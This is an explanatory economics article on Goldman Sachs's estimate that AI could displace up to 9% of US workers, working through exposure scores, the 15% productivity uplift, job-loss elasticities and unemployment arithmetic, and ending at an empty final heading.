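# Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could displace one in 11 US workers

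## What Goldman Sachs estimated and what "displaced" means

Goldman Sachs, the US investment bank, estimates that artificial intelligence (AI) could push up to 9% of American workers, about one in 11, out of their current jobs while businesses adopt the technology. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, published the estimate in this form on 22 October 2026. He started from the bank's forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity, or output per hour of work, by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported this estimate and said that, under the same forecast, slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. Briggs also argued that most of the losses would probably come in recessions.

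Briggs co-leads the global economics team in Goldman Sachs Research. His note went to the bank's clients, so the public knows it mainly from press accounts. Lichtenberg quotes it at length. 赵 covers the statistics in more detail in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, an article in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. 赵 also explains that a bank would want such a number because investors have put a lot of money into AI, and much of the return depends on how quickly companies use it to save on labor.

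The "one in 11" figure comes from the 9% alone, which refers to people who have to leave a job they hold. The 3% refers to jobs that never materialize because companies hire less, which would be about 4.9 million jobs at the current level of employment. Together they make 12%, or roughly one in eight, but Briggs does not present that sum as a count of displaced workers.

### From 9% to 15 million people

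The estimate often appears as "15 million workers over ten years". Both numbers date from June 2026, four months before the note. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), published on 25 June, cites a Goldman report from that month for a figure of over 9%, or about 15 million workers, over ten years. Briggs gave the same numbers on the bank's podcast, *Exchanges*, in an episode that the bank recorded in June and MIT's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026) dates to 2 July. Until then the bank's figure had been 6–7%, which Fortune (2026) converted in March to roughly 11 million jobs.

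On the podcast, Briggs spoke of 9% of "all workers in the US" but did not say which official total he meant. He could have meant the labor force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, or only the employed. The May figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), were the latest available for most of June. The October figures come from the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

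| Month in 2026 | Labor force | 9% of labor force | Employed | 9% of employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 170.1 million | 15.3 million | 162.8 million | 14.6 million |
| October | 170.7 million | 15.4 million | 163.6 million | 14.7 million |

All four results round to 15 million, so the choice makes no practical difference.

If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year, a modest number compared with ordinary turnover in the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, cites government figures of 1.6 million layoffs and 5.4 million hires in September alone. An average year of AI displacement would be slightly smaller than that one month of layoffs. Briggs does not expect an even pace, though, and spends much of his October note explaining why.

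### The terms, with an example

A hypothetical insurance company employs 100 claims clerks, who each settle 100 claims a month. The company buys AI software that can do, or speed up, 40% of the tasks in a clerk's job. In the estimate's terms, that share is the job's *exposure*. All 100 clerks have the same exposure, and none of them can tell from it whether they will still work there next year.

Once the software is in full use, each clerk settles 115 claims a month. Productivity has risen by 15% and stays at the new level. Goldman's 15% is also a one-off rise in the *level* of productivity, here called the productivity uplift, not a rate of *growth*. If the whole economy took ten years to achieve it, the uplift would add about 1.4 percentage points to productivity growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. Growth of 15% every year would quadruple output per hour within a decade,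 and Briggs forecasts nothing close to that.

At the new pace, 87 clerks could settle as many claims as 100 did before. The company expects slightly more business, so it decides to keep 88. It lays off nine clerks. These nine are *displaced workers*, meaning they have to leave their jobs because technology has removed the need for them. They count as displaced whether they find other work within a week or never work again. During the same year, another 13 clerks resign for their own reasons. The company replaces ten of them and leaves three posts empty.

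A *separation* is any end of a job, by layoff, dismissal or resignation, so the company has had 22 separations and only nine of them are displacements. The three empty posts correspond to the slower hiring in Goldman's estimate. (The example copies Goldman's proportions, but Briggs did not reach 9% by reasoning about a single firm. He multiplied the 15% by a historical ratio between technology-driven productivity gains and job loss.)

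The company now has 12 fewer jobs than before. If a clinic opens in the same town and creates ten jobs, the town's *gross* job loss is 12 and its *net* job loss is two. Economists at the bank have published estimates of both kinds. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) puts the net drag from AI at roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, after offsetting the jobs that AI replaces with the extra jobs in occupations where AI assists people. Briggs's 9% is a gross figure, so it doesn't subtract any new jobs.

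The difference between a *stock* and a *flow* matters most for reading the estimate. Suppose the nine clerks leave at different times of the year and each needs four months to find another job. The flow of displaced workers is nine a year, but the stock, the number out of work on an average day, is only three. Economists call this unemployment between jobs *frictional unemployment*.

The same arithmetic works for the country. If 1.5 million workers are displaced each year and each takes a full year to find a job, about 1.5 million of them would be unemployed at any time, or 0.9% of the labor force. If the search takes four months, the share would be 0.3%. This is how Briggs can expect 15 million displacements and still say on the podcast that the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. According to PYMNTS, he said this depends on the losses spreading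 over the ten years and most of the workers finding new jobs within one year. If the 15 million instead lost their jobs within three years and again took a year to find work, they would add close to three points to the unemployment rate.

The unemployment rate is also an incomplete measure of what happens to displaced workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, though people who expect their employer to recall them don't need to have looked. A displaced clerk who takes a few hours of paid work counts as employed, and one who stops looking is no longer counted in the labor force or the unemployment rate. According to 赵, Goldman also cautions that the rise in unemployment understates the number of people who lost their jobs, because some find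 new jobs quickly and others leave the labor force. The rate can even fall while employers are cutting jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports official figures for November 2026, which don't point to AI in particular, showing that unemployment fell by a tenth of a point while the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people and employers cut 6,000 jobs.

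### Common misreadings

PYMNTS used "will eliminate 15 million US jobs" in its headline but "could be displaced" in the article's first sentence. The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026) has the same mismatch, since its text is about displacing workers over the coming decade. "Eliminate" is defensible as a description of gross job loss, because many of the jobs that people leave would disappear. But most readers will take it to mean that the economy will have 15 million fewer jobs, which Briggs does not forecast. He said on the podcast that he expects "more than enough jobs" to appear for displaced workers in the long run. The 9% estimate does not settle whether he is right.

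The word "will" is also a problem because the estimate depends on AI raising productivity by 15%, businesses adopting it fully, and job loss following productivity as it did with earlier technologies. None of this has happened yet on the scale required. According to Zhao's account of the October note, only 23% of US establishments were using AI in some of their regular work, and Goldman thought most of the productivity gains were still to come.

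Some journalists conveyed the meaning of "displaced" briefly. 东方财富网, a Chinese financial portal, ran the headline *高盛经济学家：AI将迫使1500万美国劳动者离开岗位 但不意味着“失业”* (2026), which translates as "AI will force 15 million US workers to leave their posts, but this does not mean 'unemployment'". An article by TheStreet, which the Miami Herald ran as *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact*, ends with 15 million workers "finding themselves in different jobs".

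If "displaced" meant unemployed, the estimate would imply an unemployment rate far above the one the bank's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects. The United States had 7.1 million unemployed people in October 2026. Adding 15 million, with the labor force unchanged, would raise the rate to about 13%. In a video for its wealth-management clients, Goldman Sachs quotes Hatzius's best guess that the rate ten years from now will not be very different from 4.1%.

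Readers could also confuse the estimate's 15%, which is a rise in output per hour, with its 15 million, which is a number of people. The two figures match by coincidence. In a country with twice as many workers, the same 15% rise and 9% displacement rate would mean 30 million displaced workers.

The larger Goldman numbers in circulation usually measure exposure. Goldman Sachs estimates that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation by AI. *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites the bank's estimate that AI could eventually automate tasks that take up roughly a quarter of all US work hours. Neither estimate is a forecast of job losses. In the insurance company, the software could do or speed up 40% of the work, but nine clerks in 100 were displaced.

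Briggs's description of these workers changed less between June and October than Lichtenberg suggests. Lichtenberg points out that Briggs first described them as "reallocated to new positions" and that the October note calls them displaced. But in the transcript of the June podcast, Briggs uses "reallocated" when he introduces the 9%, then in his next answer describes the same people as "leaving or being displaced from their positions" and needing to find other work. The bank's August 2025 summary of its earlier estimate already used the verb "displace". The October note also kept the idea that people would move on to other work, at least in 赵's paraphrase, where up to 9% of employees "may temporarily leave" their current posts.

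"Reallocated" sounds gentler than "displaced" because it suggests that a new job is already waiting. "Displaced" is more accurate, since the 9% measures workers leaving their old jobs. A more substantial change is that Briggs said "around nine percent" in June and "up to 9%" in October, so what had sounded like a central estimate now reads as a maximum.

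## 2023 to January 2026: from jobs exposed to AI to 6–7% of workers displaced

Goldman's economists first measured exposure to AI, then estimated displacement. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani wrote the main text. The bank's best-known AI figures all come from this report: the 300 million jobs worldwide, the quarter of US work that AI could automate, and the 15% uplift.

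### How Briggs and Kodnani measured exposure

Briggs and Kodnani started from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks of more than 900 occupations. O*NET sorts work into 39 general activities and rates their difficulty on a scale from 1 to 7. After reviewing earlier research on the likely uses of generative AI, the two economists judged that it could take over 13 of the 39 activities, most of which involve handling information. They also set a limit on difficulty. In their baseline, AI can do tasks up to level 4 and people keep anything harder. Their examples show roughly where that line falls:

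| Activity | Level 2 | Level 4 (the limit) | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Booking patients into a fixed timetable | Drawing up shifts for clerks in a large store | Planning a conference with parallel sessions |
| Processing information | Working out shipping costs | Calculating adjustments to insurance claims | Compiling data for a complex scientific report |
| Administration | Routine paperwork | Tax forms for a small business | Directing employee benefits at a large firm |

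Goldman Sachs's economists estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could replace by averaging across its essential tasks, giving more weight to the important and complex ones. They assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labor.

They then weighted each occupation by its number of workers and estimated that about 25% of all US work was exposed to AI. Office and administrative support had the highest exposure, at 46%, followed by legal work at 44%. Exposure was only 6% in construction and 4% in installation, maintenance and repair. About two-thirds of occupations had some exposure, and in most of those, AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload.

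The same exercise with European data gave a similar result. For the rest of the world, Briggs and Kodnani adjusted for each country's mix of industries and assumed that AI would not affect farming in emerging economies. They arrived at a global share of 18%, which they described as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. This figure adds up parts of jobs, so that four jobs with an exposure of 25% count as one, and doesn't mean that AI could do the whole job of 300 million people.

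The US share ranged from 14% to 35% under other assumptions. The 35% figure requires AI to work with robots and automate physical tasks as well.

### Jobs replaced, assisted and unaffected

Briggs and Kodnani also used the scores to sort US jobs into groups. They assumed that AI would probably replace a job if it could do at least 50% of the work, and that it would assist the worker if it could do 10–49%. They expected no effect below 10%. Under these assumptions, AI would replace 7% of current jobs, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. Most of the jobs likely to be replaced were in legal and administrative fields.

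The two economists called these thresholds an illustration. The O*NET data contain no evidence that employers eliminate a job once software can do half of it. A job at 49% counts as assisted and one at 51% as replaced, even though the work may be almost identical. Moving the 50% line would change the 7% even if AI's abilities stayed the same. The bank still used the 7% in its productivity estimate.

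### From a quarter of work to a 15% uplift

To estimate how much AI would raise productivity, Briggs and Kodnani added up three effects. Companies save labor costs when AI replaces workers, workers who keep their jobs produce more, and displaced workers produce again once they find new jobs. The economists assumed the new jobs would be only slightly less productive than the old ones.

Briggs and Kodnani estimated the boost for the remaining workers from studies of companies that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, though they acknowledged that generative AI is different enough to make the comparison difficult. In most of the studies, productivity per worker grew two to three percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have.

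Together, the three effects would add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. The economists compared this with the rises that followed the electric motor and the personal computer, which were about the same size. Each boom began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of businesses were using it. They therefore start the ten years for AI when about half of businesses have adopted it, not in 2023.

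A productivity gain of just under 1.5 points a year adds up to 15% over ten years. Briggs gives this cumulative figure in an article in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), an issue of the bank's *Top of Mind* series, and explains that it assumes, among other things, that businesses also invest enough in equipment and other capital to keep up with their more productive workers. Without that investment, the gain is about 9%, because labor accounts for only 62% of the value of output.

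The 15% is therefore not a simple fraction of the 25%, although both come from the same occupational scores. A rough calculation, not Goldman's, shows how they compare. If companies automated a quarter of all work hours at no cost and kept output the same, output per hour would rise by a third (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). With the baseline 15% uplift, they could produce the same output in 13% fewer hours (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.13), which is about half of the hours that AI could in principle automate.

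Even so, the 15% depends on AI eventually automating the whole 25%, as Briggs assumed in the 2024 article. He accepted that many of these tasks were not yet worth automating and might not be within ten years, but he expected costs to fall, as they usually have with new technologies. The bank's growth forecasts were more cautious, and according to Briggs they implied that AI would raise US output by 6.1% by 2034. Goldman Sachs expected a measurable effect to begin in 2027.

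The term "hours" is also imprecise. In 2023 Briggs and Kodnani wrote of a quarter of "work tasks", and they weighted tasks by importance and complexity rather than by the time they take. By 2026 the bank was describing the same 25% as a share of work hours.

The 2023 scenarios show how much the productivity figure depends on the difficulty limit:

| Scenario | Share of US work exposed | Extra productivity growth per year |
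|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 20% | 0.8 points |
| Baseline | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 26% | 2.4 points |
| Much more powerful AI | 27% | 2.9 points |

Exposure is only two percentage points higher with the most powerful AI than in the baseline, but the productivity gain is nearly twice as large. The baseline limit of level 4 dates from the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and AI models have become far more capable since. Updating the limit might therefore barely change the 25% exposure estimate but raise the 15% productivity estimate considerably. But if adoption took 20 years instead of ten, the annual productivity boost would be about half as large.

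### August 2025: which jobs employers might cut

In August 2025 Briggs and another Goldman economist, Sarah Dong, examined how many workers would have to leave their jobs, which exposure doesn't measure. Their study was titled "Quantifying the Risks of AI-Related Job Displacement", according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Goldman Sachs economist warns Gen Z tech workers are first on the chopping block*. Goldman Sachs published its own account in *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025).

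Briggs and Dong examined more than 800 occupations and looked at four characteristics that help to determine whether an employer can do without the worker:

- how repetitive the tasks are
- how serious the consequences are if AI makes a mistake
- how closely the tasks depend on one another
- how much the tasks that AI could do are worth compared with the going wage

They put telemarketers, credit analysts, programmers, proofreaders, copy editors, accountants and auditors among the occupations at highest risk, along with customer service staff, administrative assistants and legal assistants. The lowest-risk occupations included radiologists, air traffic controllers, pharmacists, clergy, photographers, chief executives and residential advisors. The seriousness of errors probably explains some of the low-risk ratings. Air traffic controllers and radiologists mostly interpret information, which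 AI can often do, but their mistakes can kill people.

The study's baseline was that AI would displace 6–7% of US workers if businesses adopted it widely, but the figure ranged from 3% to 14% under different assumptions. AEI's *Goldman* (2025), a blog post about the study, uses a workforce of 168 million, which would make the range 5 million to almost 24 million people. Quoting 6–7% alone therefore conveys more confidence than Briggs and Dong claimed.

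They also calculated that 2.5% of US employment, or 4.2 million people by AEI's count, would be at risk if every business used AI in the ways that some companies already did and cut employment in proportion to the time saved. The rest of the 6–7% therefore depended on uses of AI that companies had yet to develop or prove. The 6–7% was the middle case and the upper end was 14%, so AEI misreads the estimate when it places 6–7% "at the outer edge of possibility".

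Briggs and Dong expected the unemployment rate to rise by half a percentage point while displaced workers looked for new jobs. They based this forecast on the past, when each additional percentage point of technology-driven productivity growth had temporarily raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, an effect that disappeared after two years. If AI adds about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, the same ratio gives 0.45 points, which rounds to the study's half-point.

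The forecast assumes a gradual transition, which California Insider reported Briggs thought would take 10 to 15 years. If the uplift came over five years instead, productivity growth would be about three percentage points higher each year, and unemployment would rise by 0.9 percentage points at the same ratio.

### January 2026: the "job apocalypse" paper

Five months later, in "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?" (excerpted in Edwards, 2026, *Humans could go the way of horses*), Briggs and Dong kept their estimates of 6–7% displacement and a 15% uplift. They also estimated that unemployment would peak about 0.6 percentage points higher than it otherwise would, or about one million more people out of work.

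This paper put more emphasis on what could make the transition harder. AEI described three scenarios:

| Scenario | Peak rise in the unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Adoption over about ten years | about 0.6 points (1 million people) |
| Faster adoption, or AI that displaces more workers than past technologies did | about 1.2 points |
| Both at once | about 2.4 points (4 million people) |

Each adverse assumption doubles the effect. Even in the worst case, Briggs and Dong treated the extra unemployment as temporary, reasoning that people would keep an advantage in some kinds of work and that new technology creates new occupations. Goldman Sachs repeated its estimates of 6–7% and 0.6 points in March 2026.

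### Where the 6–7% came from

Journalists and the bank itself have given two accounts of how the economists reached the 6–7% figure. In one, the economists built it up from individual occupations. In the other, they applied a historical ratio between productivity and job loss to the 15% uplift.

According to Briggs and Dong, whom Edwards quotes, the January 2026 estimate of 6–7% follows from the 15% productivity uplift and "the historical relationship between technologically driven productivity gains and job loss". AEI's article on the same paper says that the bank was "translating exposure into employment outcomes", which sounds more like the occupational method, but this is a paraphrase and the economists' own words carry more weight. Dividing 6–7% by 15% gives a job-loss elasticity of 0.40 to 0.47, meaning that each 1% productivity gain from technology would displace between four and five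 workers in every thousand.

A June 2026 PYMNTS report supports the historical version, saying that the earlier estimate had looked at the "stock" of unemployed workers. The January figures fit this description. If displaced workers take about a year to find a job, a stock equal to 0.6% of the labor force means that about 0.6% of workers lose their jobs each year, or 6% over ten years. This is a reconstruction, not a formula Goldman has published. The bank later counted the flow of workers out of their jobs instead, which gave 9%.

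It is less clear how the August 2025 study arrived at its 6–7% estimate. In its summary, Goldman says the team examined 800 occupations to find out whether productivity gains would lead to displacement, then immediately gives the 6–7% and the 3–14% range. That order suggests the team derived the estimate from the occupations. The study's historical ratio, 0.3 points of unemployment for each point of productivity growth, also suggests this, because applying it to the whole 15% productivity gain gives only 4.5%. But Goldman calls the 6–7% a "baseline assumption" and does not show in the summary how the team calculated it.

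Briggs and Dong most likely first obtained the 6–7% from an analysis of occupations and then justified the same number with a historical ratio. It is not publicly known whether the second method happened to give the same answer or whether they chose its details to match the first.

A critic would test the two kinds of estimate differently. An estimate from occupations could be wrong because the economists misjudged what AI can do or which jobs employers would keep. A historical estimate could be wrong because AI displaces more or fewer workers for each unit of productivity than computers did. The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring because they are not fully independent. The 15% uplift behind the historical estimate came from the 2023 occupational scores, and Briggs and Kodnani had assumed in that calculation that AI would displace 7% of workers.

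So the bank first used a displacement figure to estimate productivity and later used the productivity figure to estimate displacement. Most of the result does not depend on this circular step. In the 2023 scenario without displacement, AI still added 1.2 points a year to productivity growth, which would amount to an uplift of about 12%. At the January ratio, a 12% uplift implies that about 5% of workers lose their jobs.

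### What an exposure score can and cannot show

Economists can use exposure scores to compare occupations and to check whether employment is changing faster where AI can do more of the work. The scores show, for example, that AI is more useful in an insurance office than on a building site. They also give a rough upper limit on how much existing work a given kind of AI could take over, as long as the judgments about its abilities are right.

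Estimates of exposure to AI do not show whether anyone will automate the tasks. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, said on the Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026 that a system may be able to do a task when it has all the necessary information, but a doctor's office, for example, would first have to give it access to private medical records. The system must also be cheap enough to be worth running. Thompson pointed out that companies had automated only a fraction of the routine tasks that looked suitable for computers in the 1980s.

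The scores also don't show whether AI will replace a worker or help one. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs compared customer service representatives with interior designers. Both occupations have considerable exposure, but designers do less structured work and often have to visit the site, so AI is more likely to assist them. This help can still reduce employment if each designer completes more projects and the number of clients stays the same. It can also increase employment if lower prices attract enough new clients, but scores based on tasks don't measure demand from clients.

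The effect on workers also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. Thompson's example was the taxi driver, whose most valuable skill used to be knowing the streets. Satellite navigation made that skill unnecessary, so many more people could drive for a living, at lower pay. Spell-checkers removed the easiest part of proofreading and left work that fewer people could do, so there were fewer proofreaders but they earned more. Both jobs could have the same exposure score.

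The early employment figures were also mixed. AEI's *The AI Jobs 'Bloodbath' That Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) cites data that *The Economist* compiled for the three years after late 2022. The number of paralegals grew by 21%, although legal work had the second-highest exposure in Goldman's 2023 report. Employment fell by about 13% among insurance-claims clerks and by about 20% among secretaries and administrative assistants, as their exposure scores would suggest. These changes had other causes besides AI, so they cannot prove the scores right or wrong, but they show that employment can grow rapidly in a highly exposed occupation.

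In August 2025, Briggs and Dong ran a broader check and found no significant correlation between an occupation's exposure and its job growth, unemployment, layoffs, hours or pay. They also found weak employment growth in a few fields where companies were already using AI, including graphic design, marketing consulting and call centers. Only 9.3% of US companies in a recent survey had used generative AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, so exposure had had little opportunity to lead to job losses across the economy.

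## June 2026: how 6–7% became 9%

In June 2026 Briggs raised his estimate of the share of US workers whom AI would displace from 6–7% to about 9%. He still assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15%, as he had in August 2025 and January 2026, and he kept that assumption in October. The estimate rose because he changed how he measured job loss. According to PYMNTS, which relied on a summary by the investment site Seeking Alpha, he had previously measured the stock of unemployed workers and now measures the flow of workers out of their jobs.

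The new method raised the estimate of displaced workers from roughly 11 million to 15 million. The unemployment forecast hardly changed. In January it was a peak rise of about 0.6 percentage points, and in June it was a rise of less than one point in any given year. The higher displacement figure therefore doesn't mean greater pessimism about AI.

### Why unemployment misses some displaced workers

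Inferring job losses from the rise in the unemployment rate after a burst of new technology underestimates them, because some displaced workers find new jobs quickly and others leave the labor force. The rate is still convenient for studying past technologies because the US government has published it every month for decades.

Suppose new software displaces 100 bookkeepers over a year. Thirty start another job within days, 15 retire, and the other 55 each search for six months. On an average day, about 28 of them are unemployed (55 × 0.5), but a count of the flow includes all 100.

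The stock also includes people whom technology has not displaced. If companies hire fewer graduates because software does the junior work, graduates who can't find a first job add to unemployment even though they haven't lost a job. Briggs now estimates the effect on hiring separately.

Briggs probably counts job destruction, which in US statistics means the jobs that disappear at workplaces that shrink or close. PYMNTS and the Miami Herald refer to the "job destruction rate", though 赵 writes of a total job-loss rate. On the June Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs said that about 29 million US jobs disappear every year, which is less than half the number of separations. An employer can shrink without dismissing anyone, by leaving posts empty when people resign, as the insurance company did with three of its posts. If Briggs used job destruction, his 9% includes some jobs that ended this way, and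 AI would force fewer than 15 million people to leave.

### The calculation

Briggs multiplies the 15% uplift by the job-loss elasticity, which he estimates from past technology-driven productivity gains. *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, 卜's Chinese-language article about the June report, gives this elasticity and the corresponding one for unemployment. 赵's account of the October note repeats both and adds one for hiring.

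| Measure | Effect of a 1% gain | Effect multiplied by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | up 0.3–0.4 points at the peak, fading after about two years | 4.5–6 points |
| Job loss | up 0.5–0.6 points in total over about two years | 7.5–9% of workers |
| Hiring | down about 0.2 points | 3% of employment |

Unemployment would rise as far as the first result shows only if the whole 15% arrived at once, so that result is not a forecast. Goldman's 9% and 3% come from the other two results.

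With 163.6 million people employed in October, 7.5–9% is 12.3–14.7 million displaced workers. Each additional tenth of a point in the elasticity adds about 2.5 million people. TheStreet's article in the Miami Herald attributes the 15 million figure to an elasticity of about half a percentage point, but that gives only about 12 million, and Briggs has to use the upper end of his range to reach 15 million.

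This is also the simplest explanation for the wording "up to 9%" in October. The middle of the range is 8.25%, so Briggs's "around nine percent" in June was slightly high. PYMNTS reported "over 9%", which requires an elasticity a little above 0.6 and may be due to rounding. "Up to" refers to the top of the range under Goldman's baseline assumptions, so more than 9% of workers could still lose their jobs if those assumptions are too low.

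The units are also easy to misread. PYMNTS wrote of a "0.5% to 0.6% increase in the job destruction rate", which could mean an increase relative to the existing rate. If 29 million jobs disappear in an ordinary year, a 0.55% increase would be 160,000 jobs. An increase of 0.55 *percentage points* of total employment would be 900,000 jobs, and only this reading leads to 9%.

In Goldman Sachs' *AI Exchanges* (2025), a podcast episode recorded in July 2025, Briggs said that the bank's productivity forecasts had "always assumed" displacement of 6–7%. He added that a fresh analysis had come out "broadly in the ballpark", so he was apparently using it to check a figure he already had.

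### Why the 9% and the 3% do not make 12%

Adding the 3% for slower hiring to the 9% would overstate the number of displaced workers, because nobody loses a job when a company decides not to advertise a post. The same person can also contribute to both figures. If a typist is displaced and the company that would have hired them has stopped hiring typists, the typist's old job is part of the 9% and the post they would have filled is part of the 3%.

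The sum is also not a forecast of how far employment will fall. Employment would end up 12% lower only if new jobs offset none of the losses or missing hires. These build up over ten years, and Briggs expects most displaced workers to find other jobs in the meantime.

Even over two years, though, the elasticities are hard to reconcile. Employment changes only when people start or leave jobs. If job loss rises by 0.5–0.6 points and hiring falls by 0.2 points, employment should be 0.7–0.8% lower after two years, a shortfall of about 1.2 million people. But unemployment rises by only 0.3–0.4 points at its peak, or about 600,000 people, and is back to normal by the end of the two years. Many of the others would have to have left the labor force. Goldman acknowledges that some displaced workers do, but if so many did, that would be a more serious problem than the temporary unemployment Briggs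 forecasts. The mismatch could also be statistical error, because all of these effects are hard to estimate precisely.

### How economists separate technology from the business cycle

To estimate an elasticity of this kind, economists first have to work out when technology raised productivity, because productivity also moves with the business cycle. When orders pick up, a company gets more out of its existing staff and machines, and soon afterwards it starts to hire. Anyone who simply compared productivity with employment might conclude that higher productivity creates jobs, when strong demand caused both.

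Galí (1999), in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, addressed this by assuming that only technology can change productivity permanently. A surge in demand may raise output per hour for a year or two, but the effect wears off. In simplified form:

lasting change in productivity = (*a* × technology shock) + (0 × any other shock)

A *shock* here is a change that earlier data did not predict, and *a* is a number that the economist estimates. Galí first predicted productivity and hours worked from their past values. He then split the prediction errors into two parts, choosing the split so that one part had no lasting effect on productivity, and used the other part as his measure of technology. He found that technology improvements were followed by a persistent decline in hours worked. Most of his results also held in a majority of G7 countries.

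Kimball, Fernald and Basu (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology more directly. They started from total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional labor and capital cannot explain. They then removed the effect of companies using their workers and machines more intensively, which economists call utilization:

technology growth = output growth − growth in labor and capital − change in utilization

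For example, a bakery may sell 5% more bread because its bakers work faster and its ovens are idle less often. Its TFP rises by 5%, but it has no new technology, so the adjustment removes that 5%. Nobody records effort directly, so the three economists inferred it from hours per worker, which tend to rise when companies are busy. They also allowed for imperfect competition and for companies whose costs per unit change as they grow.

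When technology improved, companies at first used much less labor and capital, and output changed little. Several years later, their use of both was back to normal and output had risen strongly. Kimball and colleagues point out that simple models with slow-moving prices predict this pattern. A company that can produce more but has not yet cut its prices sells about as much as before, so it needs fewer hours of work.

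Both studies support the basic pattern behind Briggs's estimate, in which technology reduces the need for workers and employment later recovers. According to 赵, Briggs used utilization-adjusted TFP when he repeated the calculation by industry. 赵 describes the economy-wide calculation only as a model of technology shocks, which could mean either method or another one.

### How far economists disagree about jobs

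Galí's main calculation uses the change in hours from one quarter to the next. Economists who use much the same data, but with the level of hours per person, tend to find the opposite, that hours rise after technology improves. The choice matters because hours per person have drifted over the decades, for example as more women took paid work, and the two methods treat that drift differently. A third group looks for the shocks that explain most of the medium-term movement in productivity, and finds that hours barely respond at first and then rise slightly.

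Revisions to the data can also reverse a result. Many researchers use Fernald's utilization-adjusted series for total factor productivity, and he has changed how he estimates utilization. With the old figures, hours worked fell at first after news of a coming technology improvement, but with the new ones they rose. This is directly relevant to AI because companies have for years expected it to raise productivity.

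The kind of technology may matter even more. *The Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (Canova, Lopez-Salido and Michelacci, 2012) distinguishes neutral improvements, which let companies produce more with the workers and equipment they have, from investment-specific ones, which make new equipment better or cheaper. It finds that neutral improvements raise unemployment, while investment-specific ones increase employment and hours worked. *Technology Shocks and Job Flows* (Michelacci and Lopez-Salido, 2003) had found a similar split. In that paper, neutral improvements increase both job creation and job destruction and reduce employment overall, while investment-specific ones reduce job destruction.

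AI has features of both. Much of it depends on new chips and data centers, which provide more computing for the money each year. But a law firm that drafts contracts with AI gets more work out of the lawyers and offices it already has. If AI turns out to resemble cheaper equipment, Briggs's elasticity could be much too high.

The dispute over hours matters less for the 9% than for Briggs's unemployment forecast, which depends on the net effect. Total hours are a net measure, so job destruction can rise even when they don't fall, as long as companies create enough other jobs. Canova and colleagues also find that unemployment first rises after a neutral improvement because more people lose their jobs, and that slower job finding matters later. This supports Briggs's decision to count workers leaving jobs.

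### Why unemployment would rise by less than one point

The size of the rise depends on how quickly workers lose their jobs and how long they search for new ones. The following calculation, which is not Goldman's, spreads the 15 million evenly, first over ten years and then over three, multiplies the yearly number by the search time, and divides by October's labor force of 170.7 million.

| Period | Displaced per year | Extra unemployed if each search takes six months | Extra unemployed if each search takes 12 months |
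|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.5 million | 0.75 million (0.4 points) | 1.5 million (0.9 points) |
| Three years | 5 million | 2.5 million (1.5 points) | 5 million (2.9 points) |

Over ten years of displacement, the rise in unemployment stays below one point with either search time. If every search takes 12 months, another 1.5 million people lose their jobs in the second year while the first 1.5 million find work. The unemployment rate therefore stays 0.9 points above normal instead of climbing to nine points above normal by the tenth year, and it returns to normal about a year after the last displacements.

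If the same losses come within three years, the unemployment rate rises from October's 4.2% to 5.6% or 7.1%, depending on how long displaced workers search for new jobs. The historical elasticity for unemployment gives a similar answer. A 15% uplift over three years is 5% a year, which multiplied by 0.3–0.4 gives 1.5–2 points. Spreading the uplift over ten years gives 0.45–0.6 points.

Briggs's figures from July 2025 are roughly consistent with displaced workers taking about a year to find new jobs. He told Goldman Sachs that displacing 7% of workers over 10–15 years would add about half a point to the unemployment rate, or a little less, and that displacing them over one to three years would add 2–2.5 points. Seven percent over three years is 2.3% a year, which would add 2.3 points if searches lasted a year. But his estimate of 2–2.5 points fits only the slower end of the one-to-three-year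 range. If 7% of workers lost their jobs within one year, even six-month searches would add about 3.5 points.

If displacement sped up, job searches would probably take longer, because five million people a year would be competing for new jobs instead of 1.5 million. In the table, unemployment rises almost seven times as much when displacement takes three years and searches last 12 months as when displacement takes ten years and searches last six months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job. Five extra weeks would add less than 0.1 percentage points to unemployment at the ten-year pace and about 0.3 points at the three-year pace.

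### Weak points in the calculation

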